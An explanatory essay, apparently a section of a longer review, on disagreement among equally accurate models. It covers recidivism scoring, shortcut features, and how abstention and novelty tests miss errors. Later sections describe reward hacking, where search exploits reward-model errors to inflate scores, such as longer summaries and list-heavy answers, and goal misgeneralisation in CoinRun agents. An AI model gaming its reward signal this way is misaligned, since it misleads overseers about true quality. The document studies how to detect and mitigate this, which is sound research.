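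In a test on US employment records, Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 253 trees for each way of selecting the training data. Trees trained on one fixed sample of 7,000 people showed the least conflict, even though their settings differed. Trees each trained on a random resample showed much more. The conflict rate therefore depends on how thoroughly researchers search for rival models. A conflict ratio above zero shows that models in that class disagree about a person, but a ratio of zero may only mean that the search missed a model that disagrees.

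Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less conflict in data from Catalonia, where prison staff have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to help judge an inmate's risk of reoffending. The study used 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, each described by 43 features, such as age at first offence, level of education and drug dependence. The outcome was whether the person went back to prison within five years for a new crime.

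Ten runs of a search for scoring rules, with a tolerance of 0.01, produced 78 rules. Each rule adds up a whole number of points for each feature and compares the total with a threshold. On 1,881 people released in 2019, two randomly chosen rules agreed 91% of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people, leaving about 30% in dispute. Most of the disputes were lopsided. If every disputed person had the same split, 91% average agreement would mean about 64 rules on one side and 14 on the other.

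The people most affected had scores close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo also report high agreement within each age, sex and nationality group, although they advise caution about the smaller groups. Agreement stayed high as they widened the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.05.

The two studies differ too much in method to show that Catalan prisoners are more predictable than American ones. The COMPAS study used a tolerance five times as wide and a complete list of trees. The Catalan search ran for a limited time and kept only rules that had similar error rates across groups and never gave a lower score for a worse value on any feature. Singh and Castillo think these two requirements may have removed some of the conflict. If so, expert knowledge about the right rule can reduce disagreement by narrowing the class of rules.

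### How much conflict noise produces by itself

The outcomes in these records are noisy. Two people with the same features can have different outcomes because of luck or facts that the features don't capture. COMPAS has another source of noise because its labels come from arrests rather than convictions.

Noise can produce a lot of conflict even when there is only one feature and no rival to it. Suppose each person has a score x, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the chance of reoffending is exactly x. The best rule predicts reoffending when x is at least 0.5, and it is wrong about 25% of people. A rule with its threshold at t is wrong about a share

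t²/2 + (1 − t)²/2 = 0.25 + (t − 0.5)²

So moving the threshold by 0.1 raises the error by only 0.01. With a tolerance of ε, any threshold within √ε of 0.5 is acceptable, and the people between the lowest and highest acceptable thresholds, a share of 2√ε, are in dispute. If the labels had no noise, with everyone above 0.5 reoffending and nobody below, moving the threshold by 0.1 would raise the error by 0.1, and the disputed share would be 2ε.

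| Tolerance | Disputed with noisy outcomes | Disputed with clean outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.03 | 35% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 10% |

The measured conflict rates were about 30% in Catalonia at a tolerance of 0.01 and 52% on COMPAS at 0.05. A single noisy feature produces rates of roughly the same size. A high conflict rate alone is therefore not evidence of rival features, though this doesn't prove that the real conflicts come from noise.

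The table also shows that the disputed share is sensitive to the tolerance, which researchers choose for convenience. With noisy outcomes, a tolerance five times as wide more than doubles the disputed share. More data doesn't reduce the disputed share, because the acceptable range of thresholds depends on the tolerance and not on the number of examples. Unlike a version space, a Rashomon set with a fixed tolerance therefore doesn't shrink as labels arrive.

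To isolate the effect of noise, Frohnapfel and colleagues drew artificial points from three well-separated clusters. One outer cluster had only the label 0, the other had only the label 1, and the middle cluster, which held half of the points, had an even mix. Fitting the outer clusters does not favor either label in the middle. When each model was trained on a new sample, the models split evenly there, as they should. When all of them were trained on one fixed sample, they made similar predictions even in the middle cluster, because they had all fitted the same random variation in that sample.

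No rule can have an expected accuracy above 75% on these data, because half of the labels are coin tosses. The best of many thousands of trees reached 78.2% on the test points, presumably by luck, so small differences in accuracy between competing models may also be luck.

Whether abstaining works as a safeguard depends on whether the person who takes over can do better than the model. If nobody knows anything that would predict the outcome better than chance, the person will also be guessing. In Catalonia, abstaining could still be worthwhile, because a prison psychologist may know things that the 43 features leave out. A person can clearly help with the gull in the forest, because anyone who recognises a gull can settle the case.

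### Would a novelty test flag the disputed people?

Neither recidivism study ran a novelty test on the disputed records, but simple counting limits how many such a test could flag. A test whose threshold accepts 95% of ordinary records flags 5% of them. If 30% of records are disputed, the test can flag at most one in six of those, even if every record it flags is disputed, so at least 25% of all records are both disputed and accepted. On COMPAS, where 52% of records are disputed, any such test must accept at least 90% of the disputed records.

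This argument holds however the test works, as long as new records resemble the old ones closely enough for the test to flag about 5% of them. That condition may not hold exactly in Catalonia, where the new records come from a later year than the training records. But to catch every disputed record, the test would have to flag at least 30% of the new ones.

A real test would probably do worse than the bound allows, because the disputed people have middling scores, which are seldom unusual. In the single-feature example, the scores are spread evenly, so a density test flags disputed people no more often than others. The test does even worse on the three artificial clusters, because the disputed cluster is the densest. An exact density test that flags 5% of all points there flags 3.3% of the disputed points and 6.7% of the undisputed ones, by the same calculation as for the four Gaussian clusters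 earlier.

Whether these records are strictly conflict inputs depends on ε. The rules from which Singh and Castillo started their search were wrong on 24% of the training records. They count as competitors because no rule in the class does much better, but few people would say they fit the data. So the counts show that models with nearly equal accuracy often disagree on ordinary records, but not that models which fit their data closely do.

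### Errors on which every model agrees

Disagreement also leaves out the errors that all models share. If a set of models each err on a share L of people, the worst case for agreement is that the errors spread evenly, so that for every person a share L of the models is wrong. Two random models then disagree with probability 2L(1 − L), and this gives, for a large set,

average agreement ≥ 1 − 2L(1 − L)

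Singh and Castillo prove an exact version for any finite set. Their starting rules misclassified about 35% of the people released in 2019. If the 78 rules had the same error rate, their agreement could have been as low as 54%. The measured agreement was 91%, so two rules differ on only 9% of people. At that error rate, both must be wrong on about 31% of people, which means they share nearly nine-tenths of their errors.

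One of their experiments lets us count some of these shared errors exactly. For cases where the rules conflict, they propose a lowest-risk policy, which gives each person the lowest score that any of the 78 rules assigns. The policy predicts that a person will reoffend only if all 78 rules predict it, so whenever it wrongly predicts reoffending, every rule was wrong. This happened to 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend, or about 370 of the 1,881 people overall.

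If a system had used the 78 rules as an ensemble and abstained whenever they disagreed, it would have answered for about 1,320 people. It would have been wrong about at least 28% of them, even before counting those who reoffended when every rule predicted that they wouldn't. A single starting rule that answered for everyone was wrong about 35%. Abstaining would therefore have left three in ten people without a prediction, for a fairly small gain in accuracy. More than half of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test year, because nobody could yet confirm which of the more recently released people had stayed out of prison. That may explain why the rules so often agreed in wrongly predicting that someone would reoffend.

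The lowest-risk policy was 71.2% accurate, compared with 64.6% for the starting rules. It wrongly labelled about 200 fewer people as future reoffenders but missed about 77 more who did reoffend. Singh and Castillo defend this trade on legal grounds, because the law resolves doubt in favour of the accused and a false alarm harms the individual. They also accept that it carries a risk to public safety. Where abstention-only safety has a person take over, this policy applies a default, and whether that default is safe depends on whose harm one counts. The policy also benefits from most people not reoffending, so defaulting to the highest risk would have done worse.

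Frohnapfel and colleagues would rather have a person look at disputed cases. They argue that the EU's AI Act gives a reason to measure conflict for each individual, because it will require makers of high-risk systems to report how well a system performs for specific persons. They suggest that the maker supply several alternative models, so that whoever uses the system can compute a conflict ratio for every new case. This would take little effort and catch many arbitrary decisions, but it would not have helped the roughly 370 people in Catalonia about whom all the rules were wrong.

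The same limit appears in language tasks. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, trained copies of a language model called BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same. They kept 100 copies whose error was within 0.03 of the best copy's. For each sentence pair they computed a score:

score = |average prediction − ½| − average change in the predictions when the input shifts slightly

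Each prediction is a probability. The first term is small when the average prediction is close to 0.5, and the second is large when the answer could easily change. The system sends a pair to a person if the pair's score is below a threshold.

Banerjee and colleagues allowed the system to send up to about a third of all pairs to a person for review. With one copy, about 40% of the errors still went out without review. That share fell to about 25% with three copies and about 15% with all 100. The full ensemble was wrong about some 71 of the 408 test pairs, so roughly 11 errors would still have escaped review. The copies were confident and stable in their wrong answers on those pairs. All copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random elements of their further training, which is when a shared shortcut is hardest to see.

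Banerjee and colleagues report rates of missed errors, which can't be compared with the conflict rates above. Their score also doesn't distinguish disagreement from shared indecision, because its first term is zero in both cases. Both go to a person, which is reasonable.

### Different rules that agree for now

Rules may rely on different features even when few of their predictions conflict. The 78 Catalan rules agreed on most people, although the points they gave to individual features varied widely. Singh and Castillo find this agreement reassuring about arbitrariness, and it is for people released under the same conditions. It could also mean that the features are correlated in the current records, so a rule can substitute one for another with little effect on its predictions.

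In an invented example, two rules predict whether inmates will reoffend. Rule 1 gives 6 points for drug dependence and 4 for having criminal friends, while Rule 2 gives 4 and 6. Both predict reoffending at 5 points or more. Suppose 40% of inmates have both problems, 51% have neither, 4.5% have only drug dependence, and 4.5% have only criminal friends. The rules agree on everyone with both problems or neither, which is 91% of inmates.

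If a treatment programme then ends drug dependence throughout the prison but leaves friendships unchanged, criminal friends become the only remaining problem for everyone who had both. They now score 4 points under rule 1 and 6 under rule 2. The rules disagree about these people and about the 4.5% whose only problem was criminal friends from the start, so agreement drops from 91% to 55.5%. The new records contain nothing unfamiliar, because the old data also included people with criminal friends and no drug dependence, just fewer of them.

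The example also shows that a minority group can look like a set of borderline cases. The people with exactly one problem have 4 or 6 points, close to the threshold of 5, because two features point in different directions and each rule uses both. Disputes in the Catalan results also lay close to the threshold, which looks like the pattern that noise produces, but a minority group could produce it too. Low confidence or margin scores fit either explanation, at least for models that combine several features.

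Singh and Castillo raise a related worry about updates. If the prison service replaces its rule between two assessments, and the new rule gives less weight to something an inmate has worked to improve, the inmate's score may not fall. Both rules could be equally accurate on the whole population, yet the choice between them determines whether this inmate's improvement lowers the score.

### Telling noise from rival features

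No single measurement separates the two causes reliably, but several checks together can make one of them much more likely.

| Check on the disputed records | If noise is the cause | If rival features are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own confidence | mostly near 50% | may be high, for opposite answers |
| What the records have in common | a middling overall risk | a particular combination of features |
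| Well-informed people who judge the case | often disagree, or do little better than chance | mostly agree |
| Changing only the suspected feature | shifts all models by a similar small amount | changes some models' answers and not others' |

The third check is probably the most useful for a safeguard, because it also measures whether abstaining would help. However, it requires somebody to judge the cases, which nobody can do for future outcomes. The last check requires a specific feature to suspect. The random shifts that Banerjee and colleagues apply to an input are a poor substitute, because in a space with 1,000 dimensions a random step moves only about 3% of its length along any given direction. A network can be stable under such steps and still depend on one feature, which a targeted change would reveal.

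The employment records give weak evidence about the first cause. In one test, Frohnapfel and colleagues hid one of the 13 features, chosen at random, from each tree. If two features were close rivals, trees that lacked one would have to rely on the other, and their predictions should have conflicted. Hiding a feature revealed less conflict than resampling the people. Much of the conflict in those records therefore seems to come from the sample and its noise, although this test could not detect a rival that needs several features at once.

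Resampling has the opposite weakness. It is good at finding disagreements caused by noise, since each sample contains different chance patterns, but it can't separate two features that always occur together in the source data. The approach that gives the fullest count of conflicts on these records may be among the least suited to finding conflicts over inputs like a gull in a forest.

### Audits that look for the feature

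An audit starts with a suspected feature. Someone marks the records that have it and measures accuracy separately for records with and without it. In the best-known case, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited models that detect collapsed lungs and found that the models used the drains that treat the condition as a sign of it. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so the patients who need the model are those without a drain.

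An ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung and 70 of those have a drain. Among the other 900 patients, 9 have a drain for another reason. A rule that looks only for the drain classifies 961 of the 1,000 patients correctly. AUROC, with ties counted as half, shows the problem only after someone splits the sick patients into those with a drain and those without.

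| Sick patients compared with all healthy ones | Share detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 70% | 0.85 |
| The 70 with a drain | 100% | 0.995 |
| The 30 without a drain | 0% | 0.495 |

Real models also pick up some signs of the disease itself, so they can do better than this on patients without a drain, as the network Lee and colleagues tested did.

A novelty test is unlikely to flag these patients, because 921 of the 1,000 X-rays in the invented numbers show no drain and collapsed lungs are familiar from the training data. An ensemble may not help either if every member has learned to detect drains. Labeling X-rays by whether a drain is visible exposes the problem. The original data lacked that label, so someone has to think of drains and then check enough X-rays to add it.

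D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data but behave differently once conditions change. They found this pattern in their own models using stress tests, which are sets of inputs built to change one condition at a time. A procedure that could return either of the two recidivism rules above is underspecified in this sense, and a stress test for those rules would be a set of records in which drug dependence and criminal friends no longer go together.

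For the same reason, models that rarely conflict on ordinary records can still differ greatly later. The conflict rate weights each combination of features by how often it occurs now, whereas the designers of a stress test can choose how much weight to give rare combinations. Frohnapfel and colleagues, citing the study by D'Amour and colleagues, recommend checking for conflict even if every model's probabilities are well calibrated, especially where conditions may differ between training and use.

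Sahoo and colleagues carried out an audit of this kind by pasting the same birds onto new scenes. Pictures can be edited this way because changing the background leaves the bird unchanged. Records about people are harder to edit convincingly. Removing drug dependence from a prisoner's record leaves the other 42 features unchanged, but in a real person several of them would probably change too.

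## When the system selects its own inputs

The conflict rates measured on prison records are for inputs that don't depend on the model's predictions. Taylor and colleagues point out that the data a system receives in use may depend on its own behaviour. Their examples include the army that disguises its tanks and spammers who change their messages in response to the filter. In both cases other people select the inputs, but a system that searches for the best plan selects its own, as does one that training pushes towards high scores. The mistakes such a system makes on these inputs are not a random sample of its ordinary mistakes, because it is more likely to pick an option if a mistake makes that option look better than it is.

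### The best of 1,000

Suppose a system writes 1,000 candidate plans and carries out the one with the highest learned score. One candidate in 1,000 is a conflict input, and the learned score follows the wrong rule there and rates such candidates above all others. The system then picks a conflict input whenever the batch contains at least one. The following figures are calculations for illustration and don't come from an experiment:

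1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 = 63%

A person who inspected random candidates would find a conflict rate of 0.1%. Among the plans that the system carries out, the rate is 63.2%, which is 632 times as high. This rate rises with the number of candidates, from 1% with 10 candidates to 9.5% with 100 and 99.3% with 5,000. The earlier calculation for changed group shares applies here too, except that the system's own choice causes the change.

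The density of the chosen plan doesn't reveal whether it is a conflict input, because every candidate came from the usual distribution. If conflict inputs are as typical as the rest, a test that accepts 95% of ordinary candidates also accepts 95% of the chosen ones. Screening all the candidates beforehand leaves about 950 of them and lowers the chance of picking a conflict input only from 63% to 61%. Someone who compared many chosen plans might notice a common feature, but the system would already have carried them out.

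Even the worst score selects a conflict input in at most 63% of batches, because the other 37% contain none. A score with a milder fault selects them less often. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, with a fixed bonus added for conflict inputs.

| Bonus, in standard deviations of the score | Chance that the best of 1,000 is a conflict input |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 11% |
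| 3 | 33% |
| Very large | 63% |

None of these faults would show up in an accuracy test on random candidates, because they affect only one candidate in 1,000.

The example assumes that the conflict inputs are typical. A wide search can also find candidates that are unlike anything in the training data, and a novelty test has a fair chance of catching those. Experiments have given mixed results on which kind of error a real search finds.

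### Reward models and what an ensemble catches

Because people can't judge every answer a language model writes, developers have them compare pairs of answers, and train a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest predicted reward. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust the language model itself until its answers score higher. Both methods can raise the score while the true quality of the answers falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

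Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether an ensemble prevents this. A large reward model stood in for human judges, so they could check true quality without asking people to rate the answers. They trained five small reward models on its choices, with the same data but different random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. The language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers per question.

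With flipped labels, picking by the average of the five scores still led to overoptimisation. Two cautious rules, picking by the lowest score and picking by the average minus half the variance between the scores, showed none. Final quality was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but removed it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

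The setup resembles the best-of-1,000 example, because the answers in the reward models' training data came from the same kind of fine-tuned language model as the candidates. Each winning answer therefore came from the usual source, though it may have been a very rare draw. Coste and colleagues measured how much the reward models disagreed about the answers, not how novel the answers were, so the experiment doesn't show whether a density test would have accepted the bad winners. It does show that members of an ensemble can disagree about many of the answers that a search exploits. Using the lowest of the five models' scores protects the system as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer.

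Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got a less hopeful result with human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each, 25 in total. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less at most model sizes. But on two of the three tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

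Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run. When the task was summarising Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the original language model's in 90% of cases with separately pretrained ensembles, 87.3% with ensembles that shared a pretraining run, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

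Some errors survived because every ensemble member shared them, as with the background bias in image ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, roughly 50% of its answers were in list format, up from about 8% in the preference data. Training a model to write high-quality summaries doubled their length. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because summaries that make fewer claims are less likely to contain errors.

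Whether these answers were typical depends on the case. Lists made up 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so a single list was not unusual; only the share of lists had changed. A test that examines one answer at a time would be unlikely to flag an answer for being a list. But a test that measured length might well have caught the summaries that were twice the usual length. Eisenstein and colleagues think that training moved the outputs far from the preference data, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

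### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give this limit an exact form. Suppose J judges score each answer, each judge's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. If the judges don't also differ by a constant amount on the question, then

variance of the average error = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

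expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

With five judges and σ² = 1, the average has a variance of 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.8 when errors are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance rises to 0.92 and the disagreement falls to 0.08, so the average is much less reliable even though the judges appear to agree more.

No analysis of the scores alone can fix this. If every judge overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers were one point better and the judges rated them correctly. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence of quality, such as a verified solution to a mathematics problem.

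Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the search inflates the winning score. If the average error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the winning score among K answers overstates quality by at most √(2v ln K) in expectation, apart from any constant offset. The bound grows slowly with K. For the same v, it is about 1.4 times as large for 1,000 answers as for 32.

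The condition on the tails matters a lot for rare conflict inputs, and the variance measured on passive data doesn't show that it holds. Suppose the judges overrate one answer in 1,000 by ten points and score all others correctly. The variance is about 0.1, so the formula gives an expected overstatement of at most 1.2 points for the best of 1,000 answers. If an overrated answer is always chosen when one is present, the true figure is about 6.3 points. Afrin and Shihab warn against this use of the formula and derive another bound without the condition on the tails. It requires scores within a fixed range, separate data for estimating the variance, and two outside measures of quality whose errors average zero and are uncorrelated with each other and with the error of the combined score. With 80 pairs of answers, that bound was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would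 take about 100,000 pairs.

Their experiment used five judges on school-level mathematics problems from the collection GSM8K. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the test set had 120 problems. Picking by the average score gave a correct answer to 10% of these problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced the overstatement of scores, and this effect was clearer. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges did detectably better than the plain average. In a separate test, a panel of four judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

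*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that identically trained reward models disagree about existing answers in four benchmark sets, covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The problem therefore occurs even without search, but search can make it more serious by targeting such answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) does so deliberately, by training a language model to produce answers that one reward model scores highly but on which the reward models disagree. It keeps the answers whose disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. The paper describes these answers as out of distribution, but the threshold tests for disagreement, not low density, so some of them could be typical.

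### A search whose errors a novelty test did catch

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives the best evidence for novelty tests. A 3-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 512 answers to each GSM8K problem, and a reward model chose among them. As the number of answers grew, accuracy rose to 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512.

Yu and colleagues then added a penalty for novelty. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on answers that the language model ordinarily gives. The network does this well for familiar answers and badly for unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. The system picks the answer with the highest value of

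reward − λ · (error of the small network)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Accuracy at 512 answers was now 81.1%, which means about a third fewer wrong answers than with the reward model alone.

So although every candidate came from the ordinary distribution, many of the wrong answers the reward model selected were atypical by this test. One long, wrong answer looked to a person like a careful step-by-step solution. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues suggest that it stood out because it lacked the required format for the final result.

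The choice of test made a large difference. When the small network had to reproduce the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at 512 answers reached at most 74.9%. Many wrong winners were therefore conflict inputs under this cruder test but not under the one that used the reward model's features. A network that reproduced the features more accurately was a slightly worse novelty test, apparently because it could reproduce the features of unfamiliar answers too.

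The penalty also helped on BIG-Bench Hard, a harder set of tasks, although the small network was trained only on GSM8K problems. On these tasks, the reward model's choice among 512 answers was right only 1.7% of the time, while ignoring the reward and picking the most familiar answer was right 22.1% of the time.

This is a serious objection to treating the best-of-1,000 example as typical of real searches, but it gives only limited support for abstention. The penalty only has to rank the answers to one question, whereas a system that abstains needs a threshold that works across questions. Even with the penalty, 18.9% of the chosen GSM8K answers were wrong. Some of those problems may have had no correct candidate, but on the others the system chose a wrong answer that looked familiar enough to outrank a correct one.

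### An agent that runs past the coin

An agent, such as a game-playing program, influences its inputs in another way, because each action affects what it sees next. The standard example of an agent with two data-consistent goals is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. On new levels with the coin placed at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still got past the monsters as skilfully as before, so it had kept its abilities but was using them for the wrong goal.

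Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. In the published Waterbirds data, 5% of the pictures are exceptions, yet networks trained on them still rely on the background. The absolute numbers may explain part of the difference. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, used 100,000 levels, and 2% of those is 2,000, while Waterbirds has 240 exceptional pictures.

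The remedies all resemble those for images. The agent in the 2023 paper kept learning on levels with displaced coins, with no reward information, and the paper reports that it then pursued the right goal. Like DivDis, this method needed unlabelled examples of the inputs on which the hypotheses disagree.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their worst expected regret rather than maximise their average reward. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result on a level. If one level in 10,000 has a displaced coin, an agent that ignores such coins loses at most 0.01% of its average reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it, but its regret on that level is large. The paper proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal while approximately maximising average reward, but not while approximately minimising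 its worst expected regret. In tests on grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory calls for. The method depends on training that can generate levels that reveal a wrong goal, so someone has to design the game to allow displaced coins.

Langosco and colleagues correctly describe their test levels as out of distribution, since no training level had a coin in the middle. But the coin, the ledges and the monsters were all familiar, and only their combination was new. The same is true of a gull in a forest if the exceptions are deleted from Waterbirds. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives an example that a person might find even harder to spot. An agent had to visit marked places in the right order, and it learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. The test included a partner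 that visited the places in the worst possible order. At any given moment, this partner looks like the helpful one, and they differ only in the sequence of their visits.

### Asking for help at the wrong moment

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, were able to measure whether a novelty test would detect the displaced coin. They let a CoinRun agent ask for help at any step. When it asked, a second agent, trained on levels with displaced coins, chose the action. They ran every rule for when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent got the coin at each rate of asking.

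Five of the rules had the agent ask when it was unsure which action to take, but they made it ask too late. It rarely asked when it reached the coin and mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had failed to end. Overall, its confidence differed little between training and test. A threshold that would have made it ask in 20% of training steps also made it ask in about 20% of test steps, and the same held at other thresholds.

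Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, a novelty test that trains a network to map ordinary inputs close to one central point and flags those that land far from it. Applied to the raw picture, it did barely better than the confidence rules. With the agent's internal features as input, the agent got the coin more often and asked for help throughout the level, but its requests had no apparent connection with the coin. Asking at random worked about as well. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests do well because some come early, before the agent has gone wrong.

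The displaced coins were thus mostly typical by this novelty test, though a person sees at once that they are out of place. The coin fills only a few pixels, which may explain why the test on raw pictures missed it. A further experiment showed a deeper problem with the agent's features. Trinh and colleagues used the test levels themselves to train two rules for when to ask, which an engineer could not normally do. The rule based on the raw picture triggered requests in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule based only on the agent's features triggered them more often when the coin was absent (13.4% against 6.1%), mainly near ledges. They conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. Training had never required the agent to tell a coin from the end of the level, so no test built on those features could detect that the coin had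 moved.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert. The 19 test environments included mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking the expert at random was again among the strong methods. Rules based on the agent's confidence clearly beat Deep SVDD in ten of the 19 environments.

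These results are less informative about conflict inputs than the earlier study's. The benchmark's version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels instead of moving the coin, and other environments use larger mazes or blocks in new colours. Many of those inputs would look unfamiliar to a person, and the agent may fail on them because it lacks skill, not because it has the wrong goal. One finding is still relevant to conflict inputs. When Danesh and colleagues trained the rule for asking on the test environments, access to the raw observations improved it in 15 of the 19, compared with access to only the agent's internal features and action probabilities.

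### Systems that stay close to their training

Many systems select their inputs weakly or not at all, and for them the passive rates are a better guide. A network that reads X-rays as patients arrive has no influence on which X-rays it receives. A language model that generates one answer and returns it does no selecting, and picking the best of four answers raises a conflict rate of 0.1% to at most 0.4%. The rate usually stays low when a person chooses the inputs too, unless the person chooses them by their score. For example, an applicant who keeps editing a form until a credit model approves it is doing a best-of-n search by hand.

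For a system that training has changed, the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages, over the new system's outputs, the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. If conflict inputs had a share p before the change and have a share q afterwards, then

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL

For p = 0.1%, this limits the new share as follows:

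| KL divergence from the original system | Largest possible share of conflict inputs |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 6.9 or more | 100% |

Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning often goes much further. Coste and colleagues cut off their plots at a divergence of 150, so for many such runs the limit guarantees nothing. But much of that divergence may come from harmless changes in wording, and penalising it helped in practice. With their cautious ensemble rules, a penalty weight of 0.01 stopped overoptimisation with no noticeable loss of quality. With a single reward model, stopping it took a weight of 0.2 and lowered quality considerably.

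Staying close to the language model's usual answers also keeps the system from better ones. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a version of best-of-n that limits how far the selected answers may drift from the usual ones. Yu and colleagues say this method has strong guarantees, including that more candidates don't make the result worse, but they find it too conservative to benefit fully from a larger search.

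The protection may also not last. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies language models that are first trained on fixed data, with a penalty for departing from the original model, and then trained further on a reward model's scores. It finds that a stronger penalty in the first stage can increase reward hacking in the second, contrary to the usual assumption that it makes the second stage safer. The hacking occurs through answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

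In CoinRun, keeping the agent close to its training behaviour would not help, because running to the right-hand end is what it did in training. The agent failed because it kept doing this after the game changed.
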